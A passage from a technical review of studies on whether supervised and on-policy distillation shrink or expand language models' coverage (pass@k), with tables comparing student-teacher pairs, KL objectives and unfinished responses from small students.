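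A control experiment kept the forward order but began each solution with a sentence that listed the variables the target depends on and then named the chain to follow. Coverage no longer collapsed, and both models had a pass@32 of 1.00 after 16 passes, so the direction of the calculation was not the cause. However, the added sentence traces the chain back from the target, so it contains a short version of the reverse solution. The model may need to see the work that determines which chain to follow, and a stated reason without that work might not help.

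Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on GSM8K problems, with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. In one dataset each problem had solutions in only one style, and in the other each problem had solutions in both. Pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply with the first dataset, but fell only slightly with the second. Models trained on the first dataset used both styles across the test, but came to answer any given problem almost entirely in one. The proportion of each style was the same in both datasets, so a model trained on a varied dataset can still learn to try only one approach to each problem.

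### Recovering coverage by varying the first token

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the same two small models on short mathematical solutions until pass@k on GSM8K began to fall. Without changing the weights further, they then picked the first token of each response at random from the model's eight most likely options and let the model continue from there. With this method, Qwen2.5-0.5B's pass@64 barely declined, from 0.92 after one pass over the data to 0.91 after eight.

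The weights had not changed, so the model must still have been able to write the missing solutions. A problem the model can still solve may therefore go unsolved under ordinary sampling and be solved again when the first token is varied. Averaging the weights with those of an earlier checkpoint doesn't support the same conclusion, because the earlier checkpoint may contain solutions that the later one has lost.

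It is less certain that the first token is where the model lost its variety. Nguyen and colleagues also sampled the models at higher temperatures. After eight passes, a temperature of 1.3 did almost as well as varying the first token:

| Model after eight passes | Method | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Varied first token | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Temperature 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
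| EvoLM-1B | Varied first token | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| EvoLM-1B | Temperature 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

Varying the first token had a clear advantage only at early checkpoints, before much coverage had gone.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) conclude in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that changes at sampling time alone can't restore lost variety. Their result and the previous one can both be true, even though they seem to disagree. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested a different change, making a reasoning model skip its reasoning and answer directly. They also based their conclusion on how varied the final answers were, not on the share of problems solved, which they measured separately.

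### How much of this evidence comes from long reasoning traces

Most of these experiments only loosely resemble reasoning distillation. Dang and colleagues' main runs used short solutions, as did all of Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuning. The Python solutions came from a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, but contain none of the exploring and checking found in traces from *DeepSeek-R1*. Nguyen and colleagues did sample DeepSeek's distilled students, but didn't measure their pass@k. They found the students very sensitive to the first token. For example, starting with "Okay" instead of "To" led to much longer responses with more checking.

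In their one run with long traces, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of *DeepSeek-R1* responses to problems in mathematics, science and programming. They sampled the model 40 times on each AIME 2024 problem. As training went on, the model gave fewer different answers, and pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly but did not fall.

Karouzos and colleagues studied a much larger case, the 7B version of Olmo 3, whose developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The differences in meaning among its final answers shrank by an average of 62% across 15 tasks. Yet its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56% to 92%, and every model they tested, including the base, had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%. A model that is right nine times out of ten is bound to give similar answers, so its answers can become less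 varied without its coverage shrinking. GSM8K is too easy to show what happened on problems that the base rarely solves.

### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, the method that Tang and Yang used, the student first writes a response to a problem. At each position in that response, the teacher then computes how probable it finds each possible next token, given what the student has written so far. The training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new responses. For a problem x and a response y, the loss is

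average over the student's responses of Σ_t KL(P_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P_teacher(· | x, y_<t)),

where y_<t is the response before position t and KL is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each possible token by the student's own probability.

A version that takes less compute scores only the token the student wrote, using log P_teacher − log P_student. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.05, the score is −1.39 and training makes it less likely.

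As in RLVR, the student therefore gets feedback only on approaches that it already tries.

The reverse KL may narrow the student further. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, derive the best compromise for a student that learns from several teachers at once. Under forward KL, the objective behind ordinary distillation, the compromise is a weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities. Under reverse KL, it is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. To apply this to a single teacher, Di and colleagues treat the starting student as a second teacher, since training usually leaves a model close to where it began. Take an invented problem with three possible approaches, and give both models equal weight:

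| Approach | Starting student | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.8999 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.1000 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Both averages favour A. The arithmetic mean (forward KL) keeps half of the student's probability for B, whereas the geometric mean (reverse KL) multiplies it by the teacher's tiny probability. If only B works on this problem, pass@64 is 0.96 after forward KL and 0.23 after reverse KL.

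The geometric mean doesn't always do worse. Di and colleagues show that it keeps more of a confident expert's preferences when the other teachers are uninformative. If the student could copy a single teacher perfectly, both objectives would reproduce that teacher. The choice between them matters when the student ends up somewhere between its starting point and its teacher.

Ge and colleagues prove that a small reverse-KL step can hurt the student on a problem even when the teacher is better at it. In their example, the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the most common wrong answer 0.899, while the teacher gives them 0.002 and 0.997. The step raises the wrong answer's probability so much that the correct answer's probability falls to 0.00097. A small forward-KL step also lowers the correct answer's probability in this example, and Ge and colleagues don't claim that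 the effect is unique to reverse KL.

### Eight pairs of students and teachers

Ge and colleagues measured coverage before and after on-policy distillation for eight pairs of models. Each figure below is a percentage averaged over four benchmarks. Coverage is pass@k, with k = 1,024 for mathematics and factual questions and k = 512 or 128 for code, depending on the benchmark. The last column gives the teachers' published scores, averaged in the same way.

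| Subject | Student before distillation | Teacher | pass@1 | Coverage | Teacher's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | 10.6 → 18.4 | 73.3 → 65.4 | 83 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 36.5 → 41.7 | 87.5 → 83.5 | 93 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | JustRL-DS-1.5B | 36.5 → 51.8 | 87.5 → 85.0 | 86 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 19.8 → 47.3 | 79.2 → 83.5 | 92 |
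| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 36.6 → 38.8 | 52.3 → 59.5 | 68 |
| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | 36.6 → 42.7 | 52.3 → 70.1 | 75 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR | 9.5 → 10.5 | 29.1 → 38.0 | 47 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | 9.5 → 10.7 | 29.1 → 37.6 | 49 |

Pass@1 rose in all eight pairs. Coverage fell in three of the four mathematics pairs and rose in the other five.

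Only the first pair starts from a model that had no post-training, and that pair shows the largest loss of coverage. DeepSeek's 1.5B student had already learned from *DeepSeek-R1*, and Qwen3-1.7B had been through Qwen's full post-training. The other seven results therefore show what further distillation did to models that could already reason, and are not evidence about distilling a pre-trained base model.

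The mathematical losses are also small in absolute terms, at a net ten, five and three of the 130 problems in the four benchmarks. Even if no student had gained any problems, a paired test would give p-values of 0.002, 0.06 and 0.25. Ge and colleagues drew exactly 1,024 samples per problem, so the figures at k = 1,024 are noisy. The estimates are steadier at k = 256, where the first two students trail their starting models by about 4 points and the third by only 0.4. The fourth student leads by almost 14 points at k = 256 but by only 4 at k = 1,024, so the gap was narrowing quickly as k grew.

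For the pair of DeepSeek's student and Skywork, Ge and colleagues found that the model before distillation assigned higher probability to the distilled model's responses than to its own. As with the RLVR responses that Yue and colleagues examined, this suggests that training mostly favoured text the model was already likely to write.

The code results are the best evidence of expansion. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, the student with the RL-trained teacher led its starting model by 2.3 points at k = 1 and by 18.8 at k = 512, a net gain of about 71 of 378 problems. But Ge and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B in its non-thinking mode, and it may have been able to solve some of these problems with longer reasoning. Their prompt also asked for code without the usual Markdown formatting, and the starting model may not have followed that instruction consistently. The student even scored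 higher than its teacher on this benchmark, 80.2% to 77.5%, which is another reason to read the starting model's failed programs.

Coverage of factual questions may have grown because students guessed more widely. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one student's pass@1 fell from 5.6% to 5.2% while its pass@1024 rose from 25% to 32%. A student that had learned more facts should have improved on single attempts too. Tang and Yang's on-policy students learned few new facts. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that distillation late in pre-training improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts compared with ordinary training on the same text.

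### Smaller students that stop finishing their answers

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compares students of three sizes, all taught by Qwen3-8B. Some students started as plain pre-trained models and learned from the teacher in non-thinking mode, without a separate reasoning phase. Others first learned to write long reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, on either 5,878 short outside solutions or 1,524 of the teacher's own long solutions, and then learned from the teacher in thinking mode. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in 32 or 48 samples before and after on-policy distillation, averaged over AIME 2026, AMC23 and 200 GSM8K problems.

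| Starting point | 4B | 1.7B | 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, non-thinking | 0.736 → 0.791 | 0.646 → 0.725 | 0.512 → 0.593 |
| Fine-tuned on short solutions | 0.768 → 0.855 | 0.664 → 0.628 | 0.591 → 0.521 |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions | 0.748 → 0.883 | 0.517 → 0.619 | 0.399 → 0.474 |

Most of the changes are modest, and coverage fell only for the two smaller students that started from short solutions. The 0.6B student gained 9 problems and lost 22. The 1.7B student gained 3 and lost 11, but the confidence interval for its average change includes zero. The clearest gain was on AIME 2026, where the 4B student that started from short solutions went from solving 12 problems to solving 21. With only 48 samples, the starting model could easily have missed problems it sometimes solves.

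The bottom row looks less favorable when compared with the pre-trained models. The pre-trained 1.7B model had a coverage of 0.646 in non-thinking mode. Fine-tuning on the teacher's long solutions lowered this to 0.517, and on-policy distillation raised it only to 0.619. The 0.6B model went from 0.512 to 0.399 to 0.474. Only the 4B model ended with coverage well above its starting point. The comparison is rough because the models ran in different modes, but this is a rare case in which ordinary distillation from long traces seems to have left a model with less coverage than its pre-trained base.

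Unfinished responses explain part of these losses. After fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, the 1.7B and 0.6B models stated an answer in only 15% and 9% of their samples. Students that started from short solutions became less able to finish their responses during on-policy distillation. The share of the 0.6B student's responses that reached the token limit rose from 39% to 63%, and most of those contained no stated answer. The teacher's feedback did little to correct this, because the teacher almost never gave the end-of-reasoning marker a noticeable probability in responses that ran on. On problems with answers of three or more digits, the correct number appeared somewhere in 24% of the cut-off responses, compared with 4% for the answer to an unrelated problem. The student may therefore have found the answer to some of the problems counted as lost, but kept writing until it was cut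 off.

*Solving Without Stopping* also reports that no student solved as many problems in one attempt after distillation as it had in 32 or 48 attempts before, and describes this as a ceiling. This is a weak test of whether distillation expands coverage, because a student could solve many new problems and still fall below that ceiling.

### Conditions that might decide the outcome

A large gap in coverage between teacher and student seems to help. In Ge and colleagues' results, coverage rose in all five pairs whose teacher led the student by more than 12 points at the largest k, and fell in all three whose lead was smaller. JustRL-DS-1.5B had slightly lower coverage than the student it taught, so it could add little at large k. But the effect of the gap can't be separated from that of the starting checkpoint, because all five gains came from students that started from Qwen3-1.7B and all three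 losses from students that started from other models. The DeepSeek student also lost more coverage with Skywork than with its other teacher, even though Skywork had higher coverage. And in *Solving Without Stopping*, the smallest students were furthest behind the teacher, yet two of them lost coverage. A student may need a teacher that can solve more problems than it can, but whose text it can imitate.

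Repeated passes over the same data can't explain every loss of coverage. Dang, Nguyen and their colleagues saw coverage decline over many passes through small datasets. But in *Solving Without Stopping*, coverage fell after about 1.3 passes over the training problems, and the student generated new responses each time. For supervised fine-tuning, no one has yet separated the effect of repetition from that of the total amount of training by comparing ten passes over 30,000 solutions with one pass over 300,000.

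The breadth of the training data may have affected the supervised results. The run on OpenThoughts-114K, which covered several subjects, showed no fall in coverage, while the clearest declines came from narrow collections of school mathematics. But that run also used longer traces, a larger model and fewer passes over the data. Nguyen and colleagues' work on solution styles suggests that training on several different solutions to each problem might protect coverage better than training on more problems with one solution each. Testing this with long traces would require keeping the teacher, the total number of traces and the base model the same.

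The effect of subject matter is just as hard to isolate. Every code and factual pair in Ge and colleagues' study started from Qwen3-1.7B, which also gained coverage in mathematics. On-policy distillation of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on programming problems would show whether the difference is due to code or only to the starting model.

It is also unclear what role reverse KL plays. Ge and colleagues tried four alternatives to the standard method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, including one that used forward KL on the student's own responses. All four raised pass@1, but several of the five methods lost coverage on some benchmarks at k = 1,024. Because the runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and response limit, they can't isolate the effect of the objective.

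No one has tested Nguyen and colleagues' explanation on real reasoning traces. Long traces often compare approaches before choosing one, so they should contain fewer unexplained choices than textbook solutions. This might be why the OpenThoughts run kept its coverage. An experimenter could fine-tune one student on complete traces and another on the same traces after removing the abandoned approaches and the reasons for each choice. If the explanation is right, the second student should lose coverage sooner.
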